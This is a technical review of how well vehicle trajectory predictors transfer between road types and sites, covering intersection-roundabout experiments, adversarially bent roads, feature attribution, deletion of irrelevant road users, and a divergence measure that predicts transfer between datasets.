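Predictions of which gap would be chosen transferred almost perfectly, but predictions of times and distances transferred less well. Hu and colleagues say location error increased by 2 metres, but the two increases in their table are 1.6 and 3.5 metres.

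The network's two location errors were both about 3.5 metres at the roundabout where it had trained, and they rose by only 0.8 and 1.3 metres at the T-intersection. The loss was larger when measured against the reference model, evidently because the T-intersection was easier to forecast for a model that had trained there. However, the reference model had an advantage. Hu and colleagues split the data points at random, so its training and test sets may contain nearly identical moments.

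### From an intersection to a roundabout with HATN

*Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced HATN, which turns the chosen gap into a trajectory. A version of the semantic graph network estimates how far the vehicle will travel in the next three seconds. A second network combines that distance with the vehicle's last second of motion and produces the positions in between. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared HATN with more predictors.

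Wang and colleagues trained HATN on 80 percent of 19,084 data points from a five-way intersection without traffic lights, then tested it on 9,711 data points from an eight-way roundabout. Both sites are in the INTERACTION dataset. The table gives the ADE over three seconds for HATN and some of the predictors they compared it with.

| Predictor | Intersection | Roundabout | Increase | Increase in percent |
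|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: follow the car ahead | 2.85 m | 5.27 m | 2.42 m | 85% |
| Rule: also yield to cars on crossing paths | 3.18 m | 4.64 m | 1.46 m | 46% |
| Plain recurrent network | 1.32 m | 2.20 m | 0.89 m | 67% |
| GRIP++ | 0.95 m | 1.54 m | 0.59 m | 63% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.51 m | 1.25 m | 0.74 m | 145% |
| HATN | 0.30 m | 0.82 m | 0.51 m | 171% |

HATN had the lowest error at the roundabout, and its error increased the least in metres but the most in percent. Whether it is the most transferable predictor in the table therefore depends on the measure used. Metres are probably the better measure for a planner that has to keep clear of other cars.

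Wang and colleagues' tables include no reference model trained at the roundabout, but the two rules are a rough substitute. Their settings came from an earlier study of urban driving, so neither rule was fitted to the intersection. Their errors still rose by 46 and 85 percent at the roundabout, which suggests that it was harder, at least for rules like these. HATN's 171 percent increase therefore probably reflects both the roundabout's difficulty and its unfamiliarity, in unknown proportions.

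As in the 2020 experiment, accuracy on the choice of gap held up after the move. HATN scored 90.5 percent at the intersection and 90.7 percent at the roundabout, but the error in the estimated distance rose from 0.94 to 1.70 metres. The second network also lost accuracy. When Wang and colleagues supplied the true distance instead of the estimate, the best version had an ADE of 0.10 metres at the intersection and 0.42 metres at the roundabout.

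The gap description also contributed less than its role in the design might suggest. Adding the estimated distance reduced ADE by 26 percent at the intersection but only 10 percent at the roundabout. Transfer improved far more when the second network predicted each step as a change from the last one and encoded positions relative to the vehicle's current location, which cut the roundabout ADE from 2.23 to 0.96 metres.

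A final module adjusts the network's parameters during operation, based on the network's most recent errors. At the roundabout, it reduced the ADE over the first 0.3 seconds from 7.3 to 5.2 centimetres, but the three-second ADE did not change.

### What the gap description leaves out

Hu and colleagues assume that the vehicle's true path is known. This assumption removes much of the difficulty at a roundabout, where other drivers often cannot tell which exit a car will take. Their algorithm can run once for each possible path, but a separate method must then estimate how likely each path is. HATN instead matches each vehicle to the lane that best fits its track.

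Both experiments cover only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists. Hu and colleagues also chose two urban sites with the same speed limit and assumed that people drive similarly at both. They expect worse results if driving style changes too, for example between countries.

Distance along the lane (a Frenet coordinate) also leaves out the shape of the road. A conflict point thirty metres ahead has the same coordinate whether the road is straight or curves round a tight central island, but drivers take longer to cover the curve. This may partly explain why the models' predictions of which gap a driver would choose transferred so much better than their predictions of timing.

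### Both directions between inD and rounD

*SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) tested transfer from intersections to roundabouts and from roundabouts to intersections. The model is a graph neural network in which each road user is a node linked to every other road user within 20 metres. Its inputs are each road user's position, heading and type, without a lane map. The intersections came from the inD dataset and the roundabouts from rounD, which were recorded in the same country using the same method.

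| Test data | Trained on the same road type (ADE / FDE) | Trained on the other road type (ADE / FDE) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| inD intersections | 0.33 / 0.52 m | 0.54 / 1.02 m | 64% / 96% |
| rounD roundabouts | 1.22 / 2.55 m | 1.38 / 3.45 m | 13% / 35% |

A model trained at roundabouts and tested at intersections had a larger percentage increase in error than one trained at intersections and tested at roundabouts. In metres, however, its final error grew less, by 0.50 compared with 0.90. The percentage increase at intersections was large partly because the reference model's error there was so small.

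The averages for rounD also combine opposite results. The model trained on intersections did better than the reference model trained on roundabouts at the smaller roundabouts, but worse at the larger ones. Carrasco and colleagues point out that vehicles take straighter paths through small roundabouts, and that rounD supplied only half as many training sequences as inD. A reference model with half the data is a weak standard, so the 13 percent may understate the loss.

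They also held out a single intersection. SCOUT's ADE at inD's fourth intersection was 0.40 metres over 4.8 seconds when the training data included recordings from there, and 0.56 metres when it didn't. The two figures don't come from exactly the same recordings, and the second model was also trained on fewer sites. But the error rose by about 40 percent even though the road type stayed the same, so some of the loss of accuracy between inD and rounD could also be due to the sites being new.

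### A new site or a new road type

In *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (2021), Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues tested enough combinations of training and test sites to separate these two causes. Their transformer uses 3.2 seconds of a vehicle's own track to predict its next 4.8 seconds, without a map or data on other road users. They trained it on recordings from the test sites, from other sites of the same type, and from the other road type.

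| Test roads | ADE, training included the test sites | ADE, other sites of the same type | ADE, other road type |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounD roundabouts | 1.88 m | 6.59 to 6.68 m | 5.87 m |
| inD intersections | 1.07 m | 1.46 to 7.67 m | 3.27 m |
| INTERACTION roundabouts | 2.75 m | 4.27 to 4.46 m | 5.04 m |
| INTERACTION intersections | 2.09 m | 2.54 to 3.27 m | 2.99 m |

The 1.07-metre figure for inD includes pedestrians and cyclists, who move more slowly, so it is too low for a fair comparison. The ranges cover one held-out site at a time, while the last column covers all sites of the type.

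Most of the loss in accuracy appears at any new site, even one of the same road type. On the rounD roundabouts, a model trained on two roundabouts and tested on the third had an ADE of about 6.6 metres, while one trained only on intersections did slightly better, at 5.87 metres. On inD, ADE averaged 3.5 metres across the four held-out intersections when the model trained on other intersections, and 3.3 metres when it trained on roundabouts. Changing the road type increased the error further only on the INTERACTION roundabouts, by roughly 0.7 metres, and Quintanar and colleagues held out just two of the five sites there.

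The reported loss from intersections to roundabouts therefore depends heavily on the baseline. On roundabouts, the ADE of a model trained on intersections is 212 percent higher than that of a model trained at the same rounD sites, but 12 percent lower than that of models trained on other roundabouts. The second comparison is the relevant one for a car that comes to a roundabout nobody has recorded.

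This result depends on the predictor, though. Without a map, the network cannot infer from its input where the road bends. It can partly compensate at a familiar site, because vehicles approaching from one direction tend to take the same few paths. That knowledge is useless at a new site, whatever the road type. A predictor with a map might lose less accuracy at a new roundabout after training on others, so the road type would matter more.

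The same study has only one result for merges. A model trained on highD's motorways had an ADE of 2.45 metres on INTERACTION's merges, compared with 1.19 metres on highD. The study had no model trained on merges for comparison, so the higher error could be due to harder scenes, a new dataset or a new road type.

### Bending the road

Few sites have been recorded by drone, but a program can alter the map of any scene. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this with scenes from the original Argoverse dataset. They turn each scene so that the vehicle drives along the $x$ axis, and then shift every point of the road sideways:

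$$\tilde{s} = (s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b))$$

Here $(s_x, s_y)$ is a point on a lane, and $f$ is zero for negative values, so the road stays as it was up to a distance $b$, which they set to 5 metres. Three functions supply the bends. The simplest is a single turn:

$$f(u) = \begin{cases} \alpha_2 u^{\alpha_3}, & 0 \le u \le \alpha_1 \\ \text{a straight line continuing at the same slope}, & u > \alpha_1 \end{cases}$$

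One of the paper's illustrations uses $\alpha_1 = 10$, $\alpha_2 = 0.002$ and $\alpha_3 = 3$. Ten metres into the bend, the road has moved 0.002 × 10³ = 2 metres to the side and has a slope of 0.6, an angle of about 31 degrees. It runs straight from there. A double turn subtracts a second copy of the same function that starts later. If the second copy starts 10 metres later, the road ends up parallel to its old course and 6 metres to the side. The third function, a cosine wave, makes the road swing back and forth.

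A car recorded at 60 km/h on a straight road might not get round such a bend. Bahari and colleagues therefore cap the speed at

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.7), $g$ is gravity and $R$ is the tightest radius in the altered road. In the single turn above, the tightest radius is about 12.7 metres, so the cap is √(0.7 × 9.81 × 12.7), or 9.3 metres per second (34 km/h). If the recorded car was faster, they slow down its past track before the predictor receives it.

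For each scene and predictor, a search tries up to 60 alterations and keeps the one that puts the largest share of predicted positions off the road. The table shows the percentage of scenes with at least one predicted position off the road.

| Predictor | Original scenes | Worst single turn | Worst of all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 66% |
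| Rule: follow the lane's centre | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For each of the three neural networks, more than 60 percent of the scenes could be altered to make it fail. This figure comes from searching for the worst alteration to each scene, and randomly chosen bends would cause fewer failures. The failures carry over between models to some extent. WIMP also predicted off-road trajectories in 61 percent of the scenes chosen because LaneGCN failed on them.

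Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks rely too much on the past track. In most training scenes, the last two seconds of motion already show where the car is going, so a network can predict well with little use of the map. But the past track gives no sign of a bend that begins just ahead of the car. This is the same shortcut as holding the present heading when a car is ahead, but here the researchers could produce the failure deliberately.

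They then trained LaneGCN for ten more passes over a mixture of original and altered scenes. The share of altered scenes with an off-road forecast fell from 66 to 46 percent, with the largest gain on the sharpest bends. Errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres ADE and 2.98 metres FDE. The test used the same three functions as the extra training, so it is weak evidence about other unfamiliar layouts. The remaining 46 percent is also high, given that a simple lane-following rule never fails on these roads.

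### Whether the altered roads are realistic

A failure on an altered road matters less if no real road looks like it. Bahari and colleagues address this partly through the success of the lane-following rule, which shows that a car could drive the altered roads at the given speed. They also searched 20,000 random map squares, 200 metres on a side, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, using LaneGCN's map-reading component to find the ten squares most similar to an altered scene. LaneGCN also made off-road forecasts at some of these real places.

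The paper's examples of failures at real locations show that such roads exist, but not how common they are. The paper gives no failure rate for those locations.

The cars' motion may be less realistic than the roads. The formula allows a car to corner at the limit of its grip, which few drivers do. A driver 5 metres from a sharp bend would normally already be braking, but the past tracks in the altered scenes are only slower where the cap requires it and do not show the car slowing down for the bend. Real tracks would often show this braking, which would help the predictor anticipate the bend, so the test probably overstates how often forecasts would leave the road in practice.

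### Why transfer is uneven

Part of the difference between directions comes from the test roads. In Quintanar and colleagues' results, the ADE was 5.87 metres from inD to rounD and 3.27 metres from rounD to inD, but neither direction shows any loss compared with models trained on other sites of the target type. At rounD's roundabouts, the ADE was between 5.3 and 6.7 metres whenever the test site was new, whether the model had trained on intersections, other rounD roundabouts or INTERACTION's roundabouts.

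Vehicles can also move very differently on roads of the same type. A car going straight on at a small roundabout follows a nearly straight path, and inD contains many similar tracks from intersections. At a large roundabout, it follows a long curve at speed, which is rarely necessary at an intersection. This could explain SCOUT's opposite results at small and large roundabouts, although the difference in training data could also have contributed.

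Intersections differ just as much from one another. Quintanar and colleagues' model had an ADE of 1.46 metres at one held-out inD intersection and 7.67 metres at another. They suggest that the second had no close counterpart among the other three. Small technical choices also changed the results substantially. When they doubled the number of positions per second, the final error fell by about half a metre at two of the intersections and rose by 1.5 and 3.5 metres at the other two. Because results vary this much, a half-metre difference between road types means little unless it recurs at several sites.

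There is no general answer to whether intersections or roundabouts are harder. Carrasco and colleagues found roundabouts harder, because of the curved paths and higher speeds. Wang and colleagues considered choosing a gap harder at the intersection, because a driver there has to deal with vehicles from several directions at once, but the distance errors in their study were larger at the roundabout.

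### Newer predictors

Much of this may not apply to current models. The neural networks in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and several had no lane map. A predictor trained on Waymo or Argoverse 2 has data from six cities, so a new site is a much smaller change for it than for a network trained at one intersection.

The newer tests differ too much from the older ones to show whether transfer between road types has improved. The open-world loss of 14.7 percent in *LongComp* is far below the losses in most of the older experiments, but its splits do not separate road types. Tests of Argoverse 2 models at German roundabouts change the road type, but they also change the country and the recording method.

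## Which input features predictors use, and how this affects transfer

Bahari and colleagues suspected that predictors rely too much on a vehicle's past track and too little on the map. Feature attribution can show how much each input contributes. In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) applied it to VectorNet, the same type of network as in Winkelmann's experiment.

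### Integrated gradients

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing information. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly a score $F$ responds to a small change in each input number:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

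A made-up predictor estimates how far a car will travel in three seconds as $2v + u$, where $v$ is the car's own speed and $u$ is the speed of the car ahead. Both speeds are 10 metres per second, and the car actually travels 30 metres. The score is the negative of the squared error. With both speeds set to zero as the baseline, the forecast is 0 metres and the score is −900. With the actual speeds, the score is 0. Integrated gradients attributes 600 of this increase to the car's own speed and 300 to the speed of the car ahead, a ratio of 67:33. The attributions always sum to the total change in score, which here is 900.

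Lu and colleagues also use the negative squared error as the score, so their attributions measure contributions to accuracy. Each of VectorNet's input vectors holds a start point, an end point, a type, an identifying number and, for road users, speed, heading and size. The baseline sets types and identifying numbers to zero. It uses random noise for positions and speeds, because a speed of zero would mean a stationary car, not a missing value. Lu and colleagues then add up the attributions for each kind of vector to get the shares contributed by the target's own track, other road users' tracks and the map.

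### From a merge or a roundabout to an intersection

Lu and colleagues trained a separate copy of VectorNet at each of six INTERACTION sites and tested every copy at all six. The models forecast three seconds from one second of history. A forecast counts as a miss if its end point is off by more than 1 metre sideways or by more than a lengthwise limit of 1 to 2 metres, depending on speed. The results below are for one US intersection without traffic lights.

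| Training site | Training samples | Miss rate at the US intersection |
|---|---|---|
| The same intersection | 127,567 | 27% |
| US roundabout | 99,964 | 53% |
| Another US intersection | 48,784 | 64% |
| German roundabout | 10,839 | 75% |
| Chinese merge, on-ramp | 76,439 | 89% |
| Chinese merge, main carriageway | 45,618 | 89% |

The model trained on the US roundabout did better at this intersection than the model trained on another intersection, though it also had twice as much training data. The German roundabout model did better than the two merge models with far fewer samples, so lack of data does not explain the merge models' poor results. The merges were the only Chinese sites, so local driving habits may have contributed.

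Lu and colleagues then computed attributions at the intersection for two of these models. In the model trained on the main carriageway of the Chinese merge, the target's own track accounted for 68 percent of the attribution, other road users for 28 percent and the map for 4 percent. In the model trained at the US roundabout, the shares were 58, 26 and 16 percent, respectively.

The training sites plausibly explain this difference. On a nearly straight carriageway, the lane map adds little to what a car's track already shows, so using it barely reduces a network's training error. At a roundabout, the road keeps curving away from a car's current heading.

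Relying on the past track is risky when a bend or turn has not yet begun. Suppose a car at 5 metres per second drives straight for one more second and then turns right with a radius of 8 metres. Three seconds into the forecast, it is 6 metres from where its past motion would have taken it. The map shows where the car would go if it turned, but not whether it will turn.

Still, two models are a small sample, and they differed in the amount of training data as well as in the road. Lu and colleagues report no shares for the model trained at the intersection, so it is unknown how much a good predictor would use the map there. The 4 percent may also be partly a result of the failure. The attribution divides up accuracy, so the map receives a small share when a model cannot interpret it and gains little accuracy from it.

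### Why attribution does not prove cause

Suppose both cars in the made-up example always drove at the same speed in the training data. The formulas $2v + u$, $3v$ and $3u$ would then fit equally well, but their attribution ratios would be 67:33, 100:0 and 0:100. Each ratio correctly describes its own formula, but none of them shows what makes the driver speed up or slow down. Similarly, a network that has learned to copy the lead car can be hard to distinguish from one that has learned what makes drivers keep their distance.

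Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline had set the car's own speed to 10 instead of 0, that speed would have received no attribution, although the forecast still depended on it.

A feature can have a large attribution even if the model's response to it is useless. At the intersection, stop lines had fairly high attribution in the model trained on merges, which had never seen them in training, and the model still predicted badly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain how a model gets from correlations to causal relationships.

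Removing an input and seeing how the forecast changes is a more direct test of what a model depends on. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) did this with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one input over all possible combinations of the others. On standard pedestrian and driving datasets, several predictors used the target's past track and practically ignored its neighbours. On recordings of a sport, where players constantly react to each other, the predictors did use the neighbours. The inputs a model uses therefore depend heavily on which ones improve its predictions during training, and a predictor trained on quiet roads may never have learned how vehicles yield.

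### Deleting irrelevant road users

Such tests show which inputs a model uses, but not which it should use. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human judgement to determine the latter. Five people watched each 20-second scene from the Waymo validation data and marked every road user that influenced the recording car's driving. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, because wrongly deleting a relevant road user would spoil the test. Even so, the labellers marked only 13 percent of road users on average.

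The researchers then deleted all the road users that had not influenced the recording car's driver and had the models forecast the car's path again. These deletions did not change the correct answer.

| Predictor | minADE before | minADE after | Average change per scene, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) |
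| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) |

The average error barely changed because improvements in some scenes offset losses in others. For MultiPath++, 43 percent of scenes improved. The last column shows the size of the change regardless of direction, which indicates how unstable the individual forecasts were. Most changed little, but some changed by more than a metre.

One explanation Roelofs and colleagues offer is that the models infer where the road is from the cars on it, even though the map is also in the input. In some scenes, the forecasts broke traffic rules once the cars were removed. Models that rely on cars in this way would forecast poorly on an unfamiliar layout with little traffic. However, the evidence is only a handful of examples, and the forecasts may have changed simply because a city street stripped of 87 percent of its road users is an unusual scene. When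 the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. The same ambiguity affects the crowded-scene test by Navarro and colleagues, which also deletes irrelevant road users.

In a version of MultiPath++ trained to forecast all road users, randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

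Newer models have the same weakness. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletion with MTR and a related model, EDA, and found average changes of 12.7 and 17.0 percent. They also computed a Shapley value for every neighbour in a scene. On nuScenes, QEANet's minADE over five forecasts was 1.20 metres with all neighbours, 1.32 with none and 1.11 with only the helpful ones. The last figure overstates the benefit of selecting neighbours, because the researchers used the true trajectory to decide which ones had helped.

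Their comparison of retrained models is more informative. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the five copies agreed on which neighbours were helpful about as often as expected by chance. Attributions from one trained copy may therefore be a poor guide to those from another, which is another reason to treat Lu and colleagues' two sets of shares with caution.

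### Adding speed limits and stop lines

Richer map data might help if models neglect the map. Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Features* with QCNet, a leading predictor on the Argoverse 2 benchmark, using 90,000 scenes of their own from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, California. The basic version received only the kinds of data Argoverse 2 provides. Other versions also received shoulder and parking lanes with speed limits, stop and yield lines, or further attributes of road users such as size, turning rate and distance to the next traffic light.

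| Input features | minFDE, best of six | FDE, one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.69 m | 2.39 m |
| Basic, extra lanes and speed limits | 0.69 m | 2.41 m |
| Basic, stop and yield lines | 0.69 m | 2.42 m |
| Basic, road-user attributes | 0.68 m | 2.37 m |
| All of these | 0.69 m | 2.37 m |
| All except attributes that follow from other inputs | 0.68 m | 2.38 m |

The additions made no practical difference. In one scene, a car approached a roundabout with a stop line at its entry and had not entered by the end of the recording. The basic model's predictions favoured stopping there more than those of the model given the stop line. Demmler and colleagues suggest that QCNet either infers the extra information from the basic inputs or cannot use it.

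But the test scenes came from the same two cities and the same mix of roads as the training scenes, where lane shapes and traffic speed may indicate the speed limit well enough to make stating it redundant. On an unfamiliar kind of road, they might not, and the stated limit could then become useful. It could also remain useless, because training does little to teach a network to use a redundant input. The experiment cannot show which would happen. Demmler and colleagues did test transfer between datasets and countries, but did not compare feature sets in those tests.

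In-distribution tests may understate how much a map helps a predictor. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor that receives no map and reaches a minFDE of 1.13 metres on such a test, against 1.42 metres for one of the map-based predictors in its comparison. But Quintanar and colleagues' mapless network did far worse at new roundabouts than at familiar ones, and a map might have prevented some of that drop in accuracy.

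More map data can also make predictions less accurate. In *Recall to Predict* (2026), minFDE fell from 1.35 to 1.24 metres when the number of input map lines increased from 128 to 256, but rose to 1.30 metres with 512. This test was also in-distribution.

### Training a model to ignore unreliable features

Instead of choosing the inputs by hand, researchers can train a network to use only those whose relation to future motion stays the same from place to place. Li, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *CILF*, did this partly with invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty to the usual training error:

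$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big[\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}_s\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the error at training site $s$, and $\Theta$ are the parameters that turn internal features into a forecast. The gradient $\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}_s$ is zero when no small change to those parameters would reduce the error at that site. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, therefore favours features that allow one forecasting rule to suit every site. If drivers at a merge copied the car ahead but drivers at a roundabout did not, a rule based on copying would increase the penalty.

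Li and colleagues trained predictors on one roundabout, one merge and one intersection, then tested them on eight other sites of the same three types. This main test, which they call "cross-scenario", therefore measures transfer to new sites, not to unseen road types. Their method reduced final error at the new sites by 2.5 to 3.5 percent across three older predictors. It reduced final error at the training sites by a similar amount or more, so it improved the predictors without making them noticeably more transferable.

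*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of test to CRiTIC, a predictor based on MTR. CRiTIC adds a network that estimates which road users influence which others, and a penalty limits the number of these links. During training, noise replaces the information from road users without a link.

| Predictor | ADE / FDE at training sites | ADE / FDE at new sites | Gap |
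|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 / 0.34 m | 0.42 / 1.07 m | 0.28 / 0.73 m |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 / 0.51 m | 0.39 / 1.07 m | 0.20 / 0.56 m |

Ahmadi and colleagues report that their predictor, CRiTIC, improves cross-domain performance by 29 percent. That figure is the reduction in the gap between ADE at the training sites and ADE at new sites, and more than half of it came from a larger error at the training sites. At the new sites, ADE improved by 3 centimetres and FDE did not improve. CRiTIC did far better when the researchers deleted irrelevant road users from Waymo scenes, with its forecasts changing by 9.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for MTR. Being less sensitive to irrelevant traffic evidently does not guarantee better forecasts in a new place.

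The largest gain comes from *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its model divides its internal description of the map into two halves. Training replaces one half with random noise and penalises any resulting change in the forecast, so the forecast comes to depend on the other half. The model also includes equations for how a vehicle steers and accelerates. After training on data from Pittsburgh, it had a minFDE of 2.21 metres on nuScenes, compared with 2.62 metres for the best competitor. After training on Waymo, its lead on nuPlan was much smaller, at 1.95 metres against 2.03.

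The nuScenes result depends heavily on how the model divides its map description. In one set of runs, minFDE was 2.01 metres with 50 percent of the description protected from the noise, 2.57 metres with 40 percent and 2.44 metres with 60 percent. Zong and colleagues appear to have chosen 50 percent because it worked best on nuScenes, the dataset that was supposed to be unseen. They also tested the model in new cities, whose junctions may be of types already in the training data.

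### Choosing features for an unseen road type

In the road-type experiments, HATN's use of relative positions helped more than any other choice of inputs, though this result comes from a single pair of sites. A plausible reason is that a relative position, such as "two metres further on and slightly to the left", means the same at any site, whereas fixed coordinates tie what a network learns to one site.

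Giving the map more weight in every scenario is unlikely to fix poor transfer. *CausalVAD* (2026) shows a driving model that attended to the straight lane ahead while a bus cut in from the side. The map misled the model, which needed to attend to the bus's motion.

No published experiment appears to remove a whole road type from training and then compare feature sets on it. With Demmler and colleagues' data, for example, researchers could hold out every roundabout, train QCNet with and without stop lines, and compare both versions with models trained on roundabouts. They would need to train each version several times, because Jost and colleagues' five copies of one network differed so much in which neighbours were useful to them.

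## Scenario similarity as a predictor of transfer

Quintanar and colleagues suspected that their network did so badly at one unfamiliar intersection because that intersection resembled none of the training sites. Testing that explanation requires a measure of resemblance that does not depend on the predictor's errors. Such a measure would also help engineers choose training data for a new place, or recognize when none of their data fits.

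*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) built a measure of this kind for whole datasets and compared it with the results of 552 transfer tests.

### Embeddings for scenes and datasets

The measure uses an encoder, a single network trained on 24 datasets at once. For each road user, the encoder receives the observed positions, velocities and headings of that road user and up to ten neighbours within 150 metres, along with the lane map if the dataset has one. It condenses this into 32 numbers, called an embedding.

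During training, two further networks work from the embedding alone. One reconstructs the observed motion and the other forecasts the motion that follows. The training error is the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{Rec}(\mathbf{Z}) - \mathbf{X}\rVert^2 + \lVert \text{Pred}(\mathbf{Z}) - \mathbf{Y}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{Z}$ denotes the embeddings, $\mathbf{X}$ the observed motion and $\mathbf{Y}$ the later motion. The first term rewards a complete description of the scene. The second rewards keeping details that help predict the later motion, such as slight braking before a turn. Stoler and colleagues clustered ego and social contexts using autoencoders trained only for the first of these tasks.

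After training, Westny and colleagues discard the two extra networks and average the embeddings of all road users in a scene. Each scene becomes a point in 32 dimensions, and each dataset becomes a cloud of points. They describe the cloud with a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Its mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, and its covariance $\Sigma$ measures how far the data spread in each direction, both between scenes and between the road users within a scene. Some directions have almost no spread, which would cause problems in a formula that divides by it, so they keep the 16 widest directions and add a small fixed amount of spread to all 32.

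### Why broad data cover narrow data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. Westny and colleagues compute it from the test data to the training data. It is large when scenes that are common in the test data are rare or absent in the training data, while scenes that occur only in the training data add little. For two Gaussians, with $e$ for the test (evaluation) data, $t$ for the training data and $L = 32$ dimensions, it is

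$$D_{\text{KL}}(e\,\|\,t)=\frac12\Big[\text{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_e)+(\mu_t-\mu_e)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_e)-L+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_e}\Big]$$

The first term compares the spread of the test data with that of the training data. The second is the distance between the two centres, relative to the spread of the training data. With one dimension and equal means, only the standard deviations $\sigma$ remain:

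$$D_{\text{KL}}(e\,\|\,t)=\ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_e}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the one number describes how sharply vehicles turn. Its standard deviation is 1 in a narrow dataset and 3 in a broad one.

| Training data | Test data | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (3) | Narrow (1) | ln 3 + 1/18 − 1/2 | 0.65 |
| Narrow (1) | Broad (3) | −ln 3 + 9/2 − 1/2 | 2.90 |

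When the training data are narrow, half of the test scenes lie more than two training standard deviations from the training centre, where training examples are scarce, but almost none do when the training data are broad. If the training and test centres also lie 3 units apart, the divergence rises to 7.40 for narrow training data and 1.15 for broad, so a shift matters much more when the training data are narrow.

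*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020), a theoretical paper on classifiers, gives a geometric example of how transfer can depend on direction. A classifier trained on examples spread over a square can handle test examples on a line through the middle of the square, because the training examples cover that line too. Examples on the line alone do not determine the right answers for the rest of the square.

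Narrow training data can sometimes be more useful than broad data. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) constructs cases in which training data from a different distribution are more useful than the same number of examples from the test distribution, because they concentrate near the boundary that a classifier has to learn. In driving, such data might be recordings of drivers who only just accept or refuse a gap. These recordings could look like a poor source under KL divergence because they are narrow.

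Among the driving datasets, the divergence is 358 when Waymo is the training set and nuScenes the test set, and 36,602 when they are swapped. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, nuScenes occupies a small region inside the clusters of the larger datasets. Westny and colleagues point out that other researchers' transfer tests also went much better from Waymo to nuScenes than the reverse.

### The 552 transfer tests

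To find out whether the divergence predicts error, Westny and colleagues trained a separate QCNet model on each dataset and tested it zero-shot (with no further training) on the other 23. They cut the network from 7.66 million to 1.35 million parameters to make so many runs feasible. They measured error as the minADE of six three-second forecasts.

They compared the divergences and errors using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the pair with the larger divergence always has the larger error, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

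| Measure | Rank correlation with zero-shot error | Depends on direction |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.811 | Yes |
| Ratio of mean speeds | 0.624 | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.482 | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.412 | No |

The Wasserstein distance is the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the points in each cloud, without assuming the points are normally distributed. Both measures give the same value for Waymo to nuScenes as for nuScenes to Waymo, which probably accounts for much of their lower correlation with transfer. The ratio of mean speeds, which uses only one number per dataset, predicted transfer better than either.

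Westny and colleagues also fitted a regression that included dataset size, mean speed, number and types of road users, and length of history alongside the divergence. As they increased the penalty on extra terms, only mean speed stayed in the model with the divergence for long. The embeddings evidently contain more than speed, but mean speed still adds some information that they miss.

The divergence was also related to how models performed after fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the original Argoverse, those first trained on datasets closer to it generally had lower errors there. In a separate test on 20 pairs from five datasets, they measured how much a model's error on its original dataset rose after fine-tuning on another. This increase had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the divergence, but the 95 percent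 confidence interval was 0.403 to 0.913, so the relation could be moderate or very strong. The correlation was 0.504 with 16 numbers per embedding instead of 32, and 0.874 with 128.

### Unfamiliar data or difficult data

The main correlation uses raw prediction error rather than the increase in error over a model trained on the test dataset. A test dataset that is hard for every predictor therefore has 23 high errors, whether or not the training data resemble it. Speed alone can raise errors in this way, because the same percentage error in speed produces a larger position error for a faster car. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) reports a strong correlation between prediction error and the target's own motion, but only a weak one with its neighbours' motion.

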